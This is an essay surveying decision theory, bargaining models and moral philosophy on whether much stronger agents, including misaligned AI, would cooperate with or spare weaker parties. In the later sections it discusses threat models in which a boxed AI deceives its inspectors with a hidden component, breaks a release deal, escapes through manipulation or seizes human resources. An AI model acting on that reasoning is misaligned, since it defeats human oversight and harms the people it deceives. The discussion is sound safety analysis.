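Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends superrationality to agents too far apart to interact. If the universe is large enough, some distant civilisations may reason about cooperation as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account, although *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* stresses that no physical or causal interaction takes place. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit, all participants should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. He thinks we can get at least weak evidence of what those functions contain.

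This reasoning could give a selfish agent a reason to help an excluded party. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that an agent may help someone who can't help it in return, because doing so makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the agent. Suppose Ruth's mill pollutes a stream used by people who can't retaliate, and a mill upstream pollutes her water. If the upstream miller reasons as she does, her decision to keep the stream clean is evidence that he will do the same. If cleaning costs her 1 unit and clean water is worth 10 to her, she expects to gain if her choice raises the probability of his cleaning by more than 10 percentage points.

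The miller at the top of the stream has no such reason if she knows that nobody is above her. An agent that is sure that no other agent is more powerful might reason the same way. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, also argues that agents who cooperate through correlated decisions need not include humans in that cooperation.

DiGiovanni also doubts that agents who learn to make credible commitments will cooperate where nobody can observe them. In one well-known puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. Someone who can commit beforehand to paying gains $4,950 on average. But an agent who learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails would just lose $100 by paying.

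One reader objected that agents would do better by committing in advance to pay in all such cases. DiGiovanni replies that competition favours agents whose commitments influence observers, and disfavours sacrifices that influence nobody. If he is right, structural pressure might produce reliable trading partners without making them care about distant civilisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation lists work up to 2025, but says the topic isn't one of the centre's current priorities.

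### Norms that strangers might share

Andrew Critch, who proved the theorem for FairBots with limited proofs, has suggested that civilisations which never meet might settle on common norms. He thinks this is more promising than one-to-one bargains. Simulating another civilisation in detail would take an enormous amount of computation, and the simulation might have to contain a simulation of us. Arguments about what most civilisations would accept need less computation, and they can support themselves without an infinite regress, as FairBot's proof does. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this for centuries.

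Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. "Ask before you enter my home" is more likely to be such a norm than "follow this season's fashions", because beings with very different tastes could all recognise that a home has an inside and an outside. Critch leaves open whether any given being would respect boundaries for their own sake or because doing so served its purposes, and says evolution and discussion can turn either kind of value into the other.

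Wei Dai, who also writes on decision theory, asked why civilisations would agree on norms when they could each work out exactly what they valued and then merge their goals into a single utility function. He also suspected that many of the participants would be AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, which would make the result even harder to predict. Critch replied that merging is itself a question of boundaries, because a civilisation has to decide whether to merge, with whom and on what terms, and needs protection against partners who exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share.

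This reply shows that merging wouldn't make boundaries unnecessary, but it doesn't show that civilisations would respect the boundaries of the weak. Like the programs that prove their own defection, a norm of "take what you can" might support itself if everyone expected everyone else to follow it. Civilisations would also need to agree on whose boundaries count, since even yeast cells have membranes and people use them without consent.

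Critch presents his view as a hypothesis and doesn't claim that such norms would control anyone's behaviour. He notes that people often treat each other badly despite these norms. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

### Checking and binding

In most of these schemes, at least one agent has to know how the other will decide. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and warn that even the finite versions of their programs might take impossibly long to run. People can read each other only slightly, and companies are at best loosely analogous to such agents.

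Hal would also need to know that the program Ruth shows him is the one her machine will run. If she can switch programs after he reads hers, she is like Gauthier's constrained maximiser who can drop her disposition once her partner has cooperated.

If the traders can make binding promises but don't trust each other enough to make a large one first, they can commit in stages. Conitzer describes agents that take turns adding lines to their programs. Each line commits the agent that adds it to cooperate with some probability in the cases that earlier lines left open. Suppose Ruth first commits to a 30% chance of filling her sack and will defect in the remaining cases if Hal adds nothing. Hal would then get at most 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1, or 2.2, by adding nothing, but 3 if they both kept adding lines to the end. If he added nothing, Ruth's payoff would fall only from 1 to 0.7.

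The steps have to be small because, with our payoffs, one of the traders will eventually gain by stopping if each line covers more than a third of the remaining cases. The method also needs something to make each line binding, such as a court or a machine that neither trader can alter.

### Racing to commit first

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In other situations, there are often several possible agreements, and each party prefers a different one. DiGiovanni argues that the ability to commit may then cause conflict, because each party wants to commit to a demand before the other does. Barasz and colleagues concede that programs like FairBot can turn other games into bargaining problems, and they offer no way to resolve those problems.

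Suppose Ruth and Hal can share a cart worth 10 units in total if they agree on how to divide its use. Each can either commit in advance to taking 8 or wait. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 2. If both wait, they get 5 each, and if both commit, they get nothing.

If Ruth thinks Hal will commit with probability *h*, she expects 8(1 − *h*) from committing and 5 − 3*h* from waiting. Committing is better for her if *h* is below 0.6. If each trader thinks the other has a 50% chance of committing, both will commit and the cart will stand idle.

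Letting the traders read each other's programs doesn't necessarily help. If Ruth's program reads Hal's demand and chooses the best response to it, he can demand 8 and get it. So she may prefer a program that ignores his demand, and he may reason the same way. Some decision theorists recommend *updateless* agents, which stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts. DiGiovanni replies that two such agents are guessing at each other's demands again, because neither lets the other's demand influence it.

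Ruth could instead commit to a fair split and refuse anything worse. This works if Hal does the same, or if he adjusts his demand to hers. But he may have a different idea of fairness, or may already have committed to 8 because he expected most people to give in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, proposed that parties who disagree about fairness should make a series of counteroffers, each worse for both of them, until they reach a deal that avoids conflict. Neither would then gain by starting with a greedier demand. DiGiovanni objects that someone who expects the other side to back down may refuse to join the procedure.

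DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But he objects to the claim that intelligence guarantees this, because agents that are far from perfectly rational may have to bargain over high stakes before they understand the problem. He also worries that people might build bad commitments into early AI systems, leaving more capable successors with demands they would not have chosen.

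## When one side is much stronger

In most of the examples so far, Ruth and Hal could each withhold something the other wanted, such as next week's business or a full sack. An agent that is much stronger than its partner may have little to fear from retaliation and little to gain from trade, so it faces less structural pressure to cooperate. People disagree about how much pressure would remain, and about what else might protect the weaker side.

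### Hume on unequal creatures

Hume argues in *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, nobody would divide things into mine and yours. People in a shipwreck ignore property to stay alive, and people who cared about everyone as much as themselves would not need promises. We need justice because we live between these extremes.

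Hume then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could not own anything, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as adding to his theory the condition that people owe justice only to those who are roughly their equals in the power to make others feel their resentment.

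Hume therefore explains justice by structural pressure and kindness to the powerless by moral motivation.

Hume's examples suggest that people can be wrong about who is powerless. He thinks animals really are powerless against humans. But he says that Europeans' superiority over the Indians only tempted them to imagine that the Indians were powerless too, and that they then abandoned justice and even humanity. He also says that men in many nations deny women all property and are strong enough to keep doing so if they stay united, but that women's charm usually breaks up the alliance. His appeal to charm is dated, but more generally, a weak party may be safe if it can win over some of the strong.

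Hume also expects justice to spread. Families adopt rules among themselves, then join into societies, and societies that trade with each other extend the rules further. Mutual advantage drives this process, so the process gives us no reason to expect that justice will extend to those who have nothing to offer and cannot fight back.

### Who gets a place in the bargain

Gauthier's bargain leaves out many of the same parties, though his test is whether someone's cooperation is worth having rather than whether they can hurt us. The people downstream of Ruth's mill fail both tests. Even someone useful can fail Gauthier's test. Suppose Ruth gains 2 units a year by trading with a neighbour, but could gain 3 by driving him away and farming his field. If he can't resist, she has no selfish reason to bargain with him. Gauthier's proviso against making others worse off doesn't help the neighbour, because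 it binds only people who intend to cooperate with each other.

Other contract theories avoid this result. In John Rawls's theory, the parties choose rules without knowing who they will be, so Ruth would have to consider that she might be the neighbour. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and a strong one can ask why she should reason as if she didn't. T. M. Scanlon says his contract covers only part of morality, which leaves room for duties to animals that have a source outside the contract. Gauthier can't easily say this, because he is trying to derive morality from self-interest alone.

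The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the practical benefits of tolerance and secure boundaries often depend on the parties having comparable power. He thinks Gauthier's theory ties moral status much too closely to power and permits terrible treatment of the weak. He still admires what Gauthier describes, since it can help prevent wars, but he would rather call it cooperation than morality. He would not count on it to protect the weak from the strong.

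### How much the weaker side can get

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. We can also use his model to work out how much a weaker party can expect from peace.

Suppose Ruth's town and Hal's town both claim a valley worth 1 unit. If they fight, Ruth's town wins all of it with probability *p*, and each town suffers losses worth *c* whoever wins. Ruth's town therefore expects *p* − *c* from fighting and won't accept a smaller share than that. Hal's town expects 1 − *p* − *c*, so it will let Ruth's town have any share up to *p* + *c*. Both towns prefer any division between these limits to war.

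If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, any division that gives Ruth's town between 0.5 and 0.7 of the valley is better for both towns than fighting. If *p* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.01, Ruth's town won't accept less than 0.98, so Hal's town can get at most 0.02. Hal's town may have to accept even less, because it expects nothing from a war. In the table below, the costs of war can also differ between the towns.

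| Chance that Ruth's town wins | Cost to Ruth's town | Cost to Hal's town | Peaceful share for Hal's town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.21 |

In the last row, Hal's town is still almost certain to lose, but it can do enough damage that Ruth's town would give up as much as a fifth of the valley to avoid a war. A party with almost no chance of winning can therefore protect itself by being able to hurt the winner, which is close to Hume's test.

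The model implies that some peaceful bargain exists however unequal the parties are, as long as war is costly. It doesn't imply that the weaker side gets enough to live on.

### Why rational parties might still fight

Fearon explains war mainly by private information and the difficulty of making credible promises. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and may have a reason to lie about them. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and war would cost Ruth's town 0.1, but Ruth's town doesn't know whether war would cost Hal's town 0.1 or 0.3. If Ruth's town demands 0.7 of the valley, Hal's town will accept in either case. If it demands 0.9, Hal's town will accept only if war would cost Hal's town 0.3.

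Ruth's town expects 0.5 from a war. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that Hal's town would suffer the larger loss from war, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, from making the larger demand. That is more than the certain 0.7 from the smaller demand, so it accepts a 40% risk of war. Hal's town could announce that it would lose very little in a war, but it would say so whether or not this was true.

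The difficulty with promises arises when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the valley yields 1 unit this year and 1 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. Ruth's town has a 60% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 units in the fighting, so it expects 2 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 1.1, from attacking. By next year Hal's town will be so strong that Ruth's town would have only a 10% chance of winning. With the same loss from fighting, Ruth's town would then expect 0.1 − 0.1, or 0, from a war, so it would have to accept nothing. Even if Hal's town gives up this year's whole crop, Ruth's town gets only 1 by waiting, so it attacks.

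Both towns would do better than in a war if Hal's town also gave up 0.2 of next year's crop. Ruth's town would get 1.2 instead of 1.1, and Hal's town would get 0.8 instead of 0.7. Hal's town could promise this, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. A rapid shift in power can therefore cause a war that neither side wants, and the side about to become weaker may start it.

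Fearon also considers prizes that the parties can't divide, such as a throne. The two sides could draw lots, giving Ruth's candidate a 60% chance, and each would expect more from the draw than from a war. But if Hal's candidate lost, his side would get nothing by accepting the result and 0.3 by fighting. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are commitment problems too, rather than a separate explanation of war.

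Reading each other's plans, as the traders' packing machines did, would help both sides deal with hidden information and doubtful promises. But a much more capable side may be able to read the weaker side's plans without revealing its own.

### Trade or seizure

Fearon's model concerns a prize that one side gains and the other loses, but a weaker party may also be worth keeping as a trading partner. Suppose Ruth is now much stronger than Hal, trade with him is worth 2 units a round to her, and her discount factor is 0.9. The trade is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, to her in total. If she could seize property worth 30 from him and lose 5 in doing so, she would gain 25 and would do better to seize it. If he could raise her losses to 12, she would gain only 18 and would do better to keep trading.

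A more patient Ruth would be less likely to attack if the attack would win her a fixed stock of goods, such as a barn full of salt. But if it would win her land that yields 3 units a round, patience increases the value of both seizure and trade.

| Ruth's discount factor | Total value of trade | Seizing goods worth 30 pays if it costs less than | Seizing land that yields 3 a round pays if it costs less than |
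|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 40 | Never pays | 20 |

Greater capability also usually reduces what an agent would lose in a conflict, and it may reduce what the agent would gain from trade, because a capable agent can make more of what it needs. Economists point out that trade can still be worthwhile when one party is better at everything. Suppose Ruth can produce 10 sacks of flour or 10 of salt in a day, while Hal can produce 1 of flour or 4 of salt. If Hal makes 4 sacks of salt and exchanges them for 2 of flour, he gets twice as much flour as he could have milled. Ruth spends a fifth of a day on the flour and saves the two-fifths of a day that the salt would have taken her.

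This is the principle of *comparative advantage*. Both parties can gain from trade, but Ruth might still gain more by taking Hal's salt pans and running them herself. Trade protects Hal only if he is worth more to her as a partner than his property would be without him, after subtracting what she would lose in taking it.

### A promise the weaker side can't check

An agent that expects others to reason as it does may cooperate even when nobody can punish it. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues against hoping that a very powerful AI system would spare people for this reason. He stresses that agents that follow functional decision theory, or something like it, cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. Such an agent would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since nothing the agent did could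 change what the rock "chose".

Soares allows for an exception. Suppose a share *r* of an agent's opponents are rocks, and the others cooperate only with agents that cooperate with everyone, rocks included. With the usual payoffs, an agent that always cooperates gets 3. An agent that cheats the rocks gets 5 from each rock but only 1 from everyone else, which averages 1 + 4*r*. It should therefore cooperate with rocks if *r* is below 1/2. But Soares thinks we should weight opponents by how much they have to offer, and he doubts that agents who would punish someone for cheating a rock have most of the wealth.

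His main example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. People have locked it in a box and offer to release it if it will later give them half the universe. Once out, it will be strong enough to keep everything. Let *a* be the chance that people release it if it is going to honor the deal, and *b* the chance that they release it if it is going to cheat. Its expected share of the universe is *a*/2 if it is the kind of agent that honors the deal and *b* if it is the kind that cheats. So it has a reason to honor the deal only if *a* is more than twice *b*, which requires people to be good at telling an honest AI from a treacherous one.

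Soares thinks people would be very bad at judging whether an AI would keep its side of a deal. They might look at the AI's code, understand some of it and guess that there was a 50% chance it would keep its side, but plenty of treacherous systems would look just as good to them. The AI also has a stronger incentive to seem honest than to be honest. Soares imagines an AI with a hidden component that a superintelligent alien would notice and people wouldn't. That AI could cooperate with the alien and still cheat the people.

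Soares sees further obstacles even if people could check the promise. They would need to explain what they wanted done with their half of the universe in terms that the AI's own thinking could represent. A rival laboratory's AI might also offer the first AI a better deal than people could. People who understood a mind well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build an AI that wanted to help them without a bargain. Soares expects the AI to escape confinement through manipulation before any of this matters.

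The argument is strong against the idea that sophisticated decision-making alone would make a powerful agent generous. It assumes that people can't tell honest systems from treacherous ones, that the agent becomes too strong for anyone to punish later, and that extra resources always remain valuable to it.

### Asking for much less

If people ask for a tiny share *s* instead of half, the AI has a reason to hand it over if *a*(1 − *s*) is greater than *b*. If *s* is a millionth, people only need to be about one part in a million less likely to release the AI when it is going to cheat.

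Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this distinction in a reply to Soares. He accepts the argument about large shares, but thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of people now alive. He says Soares set out to dispute this possibility but argued mostly about a share of half the universe.

Soares does discuss a single star system. He thinks a superintelligence could study people closely enough to become almost certain that their decision had not depended on whether it would benefit them. It would need about as much evidence as 75 independent coin tosses provide, or odds of roughly 1 in 38 billion trillion. Such certainty seems very hard to reach about anything as messy as a human decision, although Soares thinks people who react this way fail to imagine how capable the AI would be.

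Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a very powerful AI would need so small a share of its resources to keep people alive that even a slight concern for them might be enough. His argument relies on a small amount of moral motivation rather than on structure. If sparing people takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, the AI only has to care about them a trillionth as much as about everything else it could do with those resources. The argument depends on training leaving the AI with some concern of the right kind. An AI that cared slightly about human-like minds, for example, might prefer to make new ones instead of keeping existing people alive.

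The comments on Soares's essay also discuss trade between branches of a quantum universe. People who successfully control AI in their branch might give a powerful AI some of what it wants in exchange for AIs sparing people in other branches. Soares replied that transaction costs would be high and that the survivors would have too many different AI goals to satisfy. He conceded that the survivors might buy people an asteroid in many places if resources became less valuable to an agent as it acquired more. One commenter said her own preferences worked this way and a tiny part of the universe would satisfy her almost completely. Agents like her have much more to gain from compromise than agents who always want twice as much.

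Even if Greenblatt is right, people might fare very badly. He warns that an AI willing to set aside a small share for people could still kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict or while racing against other AIs.

### Living under the same law

Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view that boundaries hold only because of "hard power, and ethics". On this view, misaligned AI systems would have all the power and no ethics, so nothing would stop them from taking people's property or lives. Carlsmith asks in passing whether Yudkowsky is wrong but doesn't try to settle the question.

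Law looks like a third possible reason for cooperation. It may still depend on power, because someone has to enforce it, but the person it protects need not hold that power. A frail old man can own a house because other people would act against anyone who took it from him. The economist Robin Hanson applies this idea to robots in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares people facing a future with far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees with few skills to offer care mostly about whether the inhabitants respect property rights. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their savings, although they would no longer have a central role in society.

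A small share could be worth a great deal. If people owned 1% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, their share would be worth ten times the whole economy before it grew.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggests that people fear robots with different values partly because our ancestors had good reason to fear strangers. Since then, people have learned to keep peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These methods can work between parties with different values, as long as the parties are similar enough to use them.

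Under Hanson's proposal, the weak agents' best hope is that breaking the law against them would endanger others. Suppose a hundred robots of very different strengths live under the same property law as people. If the robots take everything people own, the weakest robot may be the next victim, so it has a selfish reason to defend people's property now. The second weakest robot can reason the same way.

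But if there is an obvious line between robots and people, even the weakest robot may expect the others to take only from people. Hume's colonists kept the rules of property among themselves while taking what belonged to others, and the racial contract that Mills describes worked similarly. Hanson therefore needs to assume that strong agents can't easily make an exception for the weak without undermining the law they depend on. This seems more plausible if the robots differ greatly in strength, and if people and robots share so many firms and contracts that separating them would be expensive.

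*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* accepts Hanson's point for agents that merely want different things for themselves, but argues that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better than one that only traded with them. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which kind of AI people are more likely to get. Hanson's proposal might still be useful if nobody knows how to give an AI the right values.

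Carlsmith helps separate these issues by imagining a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, respect their neighbours and make everyone richer, but they gradually become the most powerful group and spend most of the universe's resources on paperclips. Other people keep large, secure territories. Carlsmith thinks this would waste a vast amount of potential, but he considers it very different from killing everyone and taking what they have. He stipulates that the paperclip lovers still obey the law once they are dominant, but whether Hanson's robots would do the same is in dispute.

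### Rights as a reason not to attack

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make peace more attractive to them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they compare the situation of people and misaligned AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to disempower the other first. They argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then profit from many small exchanges, and each would have more to lose from a conflict.

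Secure rights might deter an AI from attacking by making future trade worth more to it. Suppose an AI could gain 18 by attacking and gets 2 a round from trade, and it discounts future gains only by the chance that it won't be there to receive them. If it thinks there is a 30% chance each round that people will delete it or confiscate its earnings, trade is worth 2/0.3, or about 6.7, so it attacks. If secure rights reduce that chance to 5%, trade is worth 2/0.05, or 40, so it doesn't attack.

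The proposal requires people to have something the AI wants to buy, and the AI to keep gaining more from trade than it would from attacking. It doesn't require the AI to care about people. If the AI later becomes able to seize everything with almost no risk or loss, its contract rights no longer give it much reason to hold back. It may also doubt that people will keep their side of the bargain, since a legislature that grants rights can usually repeal them.

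Salib and Goldstein's approach is therefore most promising while neither side is dominant. Carlsmith thinks there may well be crucial periods when people and AI systems have comparable power, and he is interested in arrangements that would give AI systems a reason to work with people beforehand. But like Hal's growing town, an AI that expects to become much stronger can't easily promise to honour the agreement afterwards.

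### Avoidance, indifference and caution

Some people expect a misaligned AI to avoid us, ignore us or cooperate with us because stronger species often treat weaker ones that way. People swim away from jellyfish, pay almost no attention to plankton, and protect bees because they pollinate crops. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also to communicate with us, trade with us or find resources elsewhere. On this view, capability alone gives us no reason to expect destruction.

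Being able to destroy someone is different from having a reason to do it, but making every option easier can still change which is best. Suppose an AI could gain 10 units of resources by taking people's land, using up 5 in the process, or gain 8 by using empty land, using up 1. It prefers the empty land, which leaves it with 7 units rather than 5. If greater capability then reduces the resources used up by 90% in both cases, taking people's land leaves it with 9.5 units and using the empty land leaves it with only 7.9.

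This argument therefore works only if an AI would gain little by removing us, just as we would gain little by removing jellyfish. That is much less plausible when both sides want the same land or energy. Human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, even though nobody set out to destroy them.

A dominant agent might also spare people out of caution, because it could meet someone stronger later. Suppose sparing them uses a billionth of its resources, and that a stronger agent might one day take everything from anyone who had destroyed a weaker neighbour. If nothing else about its treatment of people affected its prospects, sparing them would increase its expected resources as long as it thought the chance of losing everything this way was above one in a billion.

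An unknown stronger agent might penalise an AI for wasting resources on people, and the AI would have to weigh that risk against the risk of being penalised for treating them badly. Soares raises a similar problem with the idea that an AI might behave well in case it is living in a simulation. He asks why its simulators would reward kindness to people rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. He also expects a superintelligence to recognise that it is in the real world.

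A defender of caution can reply that every agent that fears meeting someone stronger has some reason to support a norm that protects the weak, whatever else it wants. This makes protection a more likely demand than making corkscrews, but the agent also has to believe that others would enforce the norm when they could profit by ignoring it. An agent sure that nobody is stronger has no such reason to support the norm.

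Soares thinks an AI might keep scans of human brains in case it later met aliens willing to buy them, and that kind aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. The AI would have a purely selfish reason to keep the scans, but only because somebody else cared about people for their own sake.

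## Would capable agents come to share moral motives

A stronger agent would be less dangerous if becoming more capable also made it more moral. Suppose several traders, all far better at reasoning than Ruth and Hal, consider whether a miller may pollute a stream used by people who can't retaliate. The traders' morality will protect those people only if the traders reach similar conclusions, those conclusions give weight to the people downstream, and the traders act on their conclusions.

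Any of these steps can fail. Some traders may decide that cheap flour justifies the dirt while others decide that nothing does. They may all agree that the people downstream don't count. Or they may all agree that fouling the stream is wrong and do it anyway. Moral convergence requires only that agents agree on values and are motivated to act on them, but it helps an excluded party only if those values are impartial enough to include that party.

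### Judging and being moved

Whether moral agreement would change how anyone acts depends partly on what moral judgements are. *Motivational internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat averse to doing it. If Ruth claimed to believe that fouling the stream was wrong but felt no reluctance to do it, they would say she didn't really believe it. *Motivational externalists* think she could believe it and not care, much as she could know that a chess move was illegal without caring about chess.

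The philosopher Michael Smith defends a form of internalism by considering what happens when a decent person changes her mind. If Hal convinces Ruth that she ought to vote for the other candidate, she usually comes to want to vote for that candidate. An externalist can explain this by supposing that she already wanted to do whatever was right. Smith objects that a good person cares directly about her children and her customers, and not just about doing right by them because it is right. Forethought is more sympathetic to the desire to do whatever is right, because someone attached only to particular causes won't change course on learning that those causes were mistaken.

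Neither view guarantees good conduct. If internalism is right and moral beliefs do motivate people, a strong selfish desire can still outweigh a weak moral one. Forethought points out that people may then prefer not to learn things that would make them act against their own interests. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, a whole society could discover what was right and carry on as before.

### Arguments from reason

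Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition, including Christine Korsgaard, argue that an agent who thinks clearly about her own reasons has to care about other people's reasons too.

1. Ruth can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs reasons as well as desires.
2. Her reasons come from ways in which she values herself, for example as a miller, a mother or a citizen.
3. She could give up any one of these roles, but she can't act without some view of herself that gives her reasons. By taking her roles seriously, she therefore values herself as a being who needs reasons, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.
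4. Reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If Ruth's humanity gives other people reasons, theirs gives her reasons too.

If Hal parks his cart on Ruth's foot, she wants him to move it, but she also thinks he has a reason to move it, and that she would have the same reason if the foot were his. A thoroughly selfish Ruth can deny that she would have that reason. She can say that her pain gives her a reason to get the cart moved, that Hal's pain would give him one, and that each of them will influence the other by whatever means work.

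Alan Gewirth's argument has a similar gap. He argues that because agents need freedom and some well-being to pursue any purpose, each agent must claim a right to these things, and must therefore grant every other agent the same right. Stuart Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's views on intelligence and goals, that some people have started from this argument in thinking about the morality of AI systems. But needing something is different from having a right to it. If two people are dying of thirst beside one cup of water, neither contradicts himself by trying to drink it.

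David Enoch raises a more general objection to arguments like Korsgaard's. Even if being an agent in her sense requires respect for others, he asks why anyone should care about being that kind of agent. Something could predict, plan and build mills without meeting her conditions. It might not be fully rational, but it would still be a capable agent, and the people downstream would have to deal with it.

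Smith's argument relies on convergence more directly. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that what we have reason to do in a situation is what we would want ourselves to do in it if we were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. He thinks reasons in this sense apply to everyone, so they exist only if all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would, their agreement would come with motivation, because their desires would have converged as well as their beliefs.

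It is harder to show that capable agents would come to share moral motives. A selfish trader's desires may already be coherent, and learning more about the people downstream might not make her care about them. Smith is encouraged by the fact that people once disagreed bitterly about slavery and argument helped bring them to agree. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that moral views can also converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate. Anyone who treats the agreement as evidence of moral truth therefore needs to show that people reached it for the right reasons.

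Present disagreement doesn't refute Smith either. Hassan counts a moral disagreement as fundamental only if it would persist among people who were rational, willing to respond to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Nobody has been able to observe such a group. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019), in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom*, cite research in which differences in intelligence and cognitive reflection, roughly the tendency to question one's first answer, explain much of moral disagreement. If so, people who reason equally well should disagree less than people in general do. But this research covers only humans, so it doesn't show whether minds with very different origins would agree.

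In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, Scanlon's contract theory, and rule consequentialism support the same principles. Rule consequentialism favours the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Parfit had to revise the theories considerably to get this result, and many philosophers reject the revisions. Even if he was right, a selfish agent could accept that the theories agree and still not care what they recommend.

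### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reasoning alone can't produce a motive. He thought we use reason to find out what is true and how to get what we want, but don't act without a desire. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Bostrom's related *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Hume's theory would support this, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might still override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful planner so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

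Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, but an agent could be very good at planning and still lack the faculty needed for that understanding. The thesis is hard to refute with a theory of morality only because it defines intelligence so narrowly.

Armstrong defends a more careful version, because he thinks the literal thesis is false. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe couldn't function. Apart from such cases, he argues, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal. Human scientists already vary widely in their motives. Darwin was a humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War.

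One of Armstrong's arguments involves an *oracle*, an AI that accurately predicts the results of different actions. Suppose there is another AI, no more intelligent than a person, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could ask the oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips and then carry out that plan. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligent agent with a trivial goal. This is awkward for an internalist who expects intelligence to bring moral motives with it, because the system that makes the choices wouldn't have to understand ethics, even if the oracle understood it perfectly.

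A defender of convergence could reply that such an oracle would develop moral motives and refuse to help, which would mean that nobody could build an obedient oracle. Armstrong finds this implausible, because every superintelligent agent has to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if only agents with certain goals could have that skill.

Armstrong also argues that agents would resist convergence. An agent that wants paperclips and is designing a more capable successor has a strong reason to make sure the successor wants paperclips too. For all such agents to end up with the same morality, these efforts would have to fail almost every time, even when the designers knew about the danger. If goals do change as agents become more capable, he adds, they might just as well diverge as converge.

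### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how common it will be for brilliant agents to care about others. A brilliant agent that cares only about counting grains of sand may be possible even if nearly every process that produces brilliant agents also makes them care about others, just as a shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order but is very unlikely to.

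Bostrom and Armstrong both recognise limits of this kind. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't imply that we could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal we chose in practice. Armstrong points out that the first advanced AI systems will come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he thinks, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. He also says that being able to cooperate with similarly capable agents is useful for almost any goal, though like Bostrom he sees cooperation only as a tool.

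*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, because knowledge and values evolved together in living things and both serve survival and growth. That may be a good reason to doubt that an evolved creature would devote itself to paperclips, but it is a weaker reason to expect the creature to be kind. A tick's senses and appetites also evolved together, and ticks harm the animals they feed on. The argument is weaker still for systems that people design, although designers may imitate evolution.

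### Why present agreement may not last

People already agree about a great deal, which is the obvious evidence that moral convergence is likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this is not very reassuring, because the agreement may rest on goods that are useful for many ideals, such as health, and on pressure to conform.

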